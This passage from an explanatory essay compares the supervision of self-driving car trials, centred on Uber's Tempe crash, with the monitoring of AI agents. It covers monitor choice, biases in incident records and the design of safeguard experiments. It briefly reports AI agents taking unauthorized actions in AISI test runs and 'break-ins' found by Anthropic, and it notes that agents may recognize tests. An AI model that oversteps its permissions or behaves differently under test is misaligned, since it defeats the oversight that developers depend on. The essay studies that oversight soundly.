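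Using a different model as the monitor also has drawbacks. The developer's best model may understand the agent's work better than any outside model, and a company may not want to send its internal records to a competitor. A weaker monitor that catches different problems can still be worth adding as a second check, but using it to replace the stronger monitor could make supervision worse.

### What crash records leave out

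Investigators examined Uber's program in detail because somebody had died. No comparable public record exists for a trial in which each car had one operator, video was rarely reviewed and nobody was hurt. The record of one crash can show how a failure happened, but not how often trials run this way end in a death.

Suppose 20 companies run trials and five have a serious crash. Investigators find that four of those five rarely checked their monitors. We can't tell whether rare checking is linked to crashes without knowing how often the other 15 companies checked theirs, and nobody investigated those trials.

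| | Serious crash | No serious crash, if neglect is common | No serious crash, if neglect is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely checked monitors | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Regularly checked monitors | 1 | 3 | 12 |

The crash reports would be identical whether neglect is common or rare, with 4 crashes at neglectful companies and 1 at a careful company. If neglect is common, 4 of the 16 neglectful companies had a crash, as did 1 of the 4 careful ones. Both rates are 25 percent, so the checks made no visible difference. If neglect is rare, 4 of the 7 neglectful companies had a crash (57 percent), compared with 1 of the 13 careful ones (8 percent).

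Counts of AI incidents are also biased because a company has to search its records to find most of them. Anthropic found its break-ins after searching for them, so a developer that never searches will seem to have a better record than one that does.

Hindsight also distorts the record, because people who know how something ended tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. To a reader who knows about the crash, Uber's tablet looks like an obvious distraction, but in September 2017 it may have looked like a sensible replacement for a laptop. Researchers could test for this by removing the outcomes from descriptions of several trials, including some that went well, and asking safety experts which trials worry them. If the experts can't pick out the ones that failed, the warning signs were less clear than they now seem.

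### A fair comparison group

A fair comparison group for Uber's Tempe trial would be the other automated vehicle trials on public roads in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they had a crash. They should resemble Uber's in software maturity, speed, road type and hours of driving. For each trial, researchers would need to know how many people were in the car, which automatic safeguards were on, how much video supervisors watched, and who could stop the trial. They would also need records made at the time, because people's memories change after an accident.

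The researchers would have to count something more common than deaths, such as hazards that the operator failed to correct. Uber could have made part of this comparison itself. Reviewers who didn't know the study's purpose could have timed how long operators looked away from the road when they worked in pairs and when they worked alone.

Some of the totals needed to calculate incident rates are missing from the vehicle record but available for the 2026 incidents. AISI reported 112 runs without unauthorized actions and 10 with them. These runs allow a rough comparison of models, but not of ways of supervising them, because none of the runs had live monitoring designed for the test. A fair comparison of supervision would include tests with live monitoring or a closed connection, run in the same months on similar models and tasks.

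AI companies can also run experiments that would be too slow or dangerous with cars. Suppose crashes occur once every 100,000 miles. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that doubles this rate, a car company would need about 2.4 million miles of driving with the change and the same distance without it. To have the same chance of detecting that removing a safeguard raises the share of runs with a forbidden action from 5 to 10 percent, an AI company would need only about 430 runs with the safeguard and 430 without it. It can assign the runs at random and carry them out in a sealed environment with fake data. The agents may recognize the environment as a test, so the company should also check whether the difference appears in records of real work.
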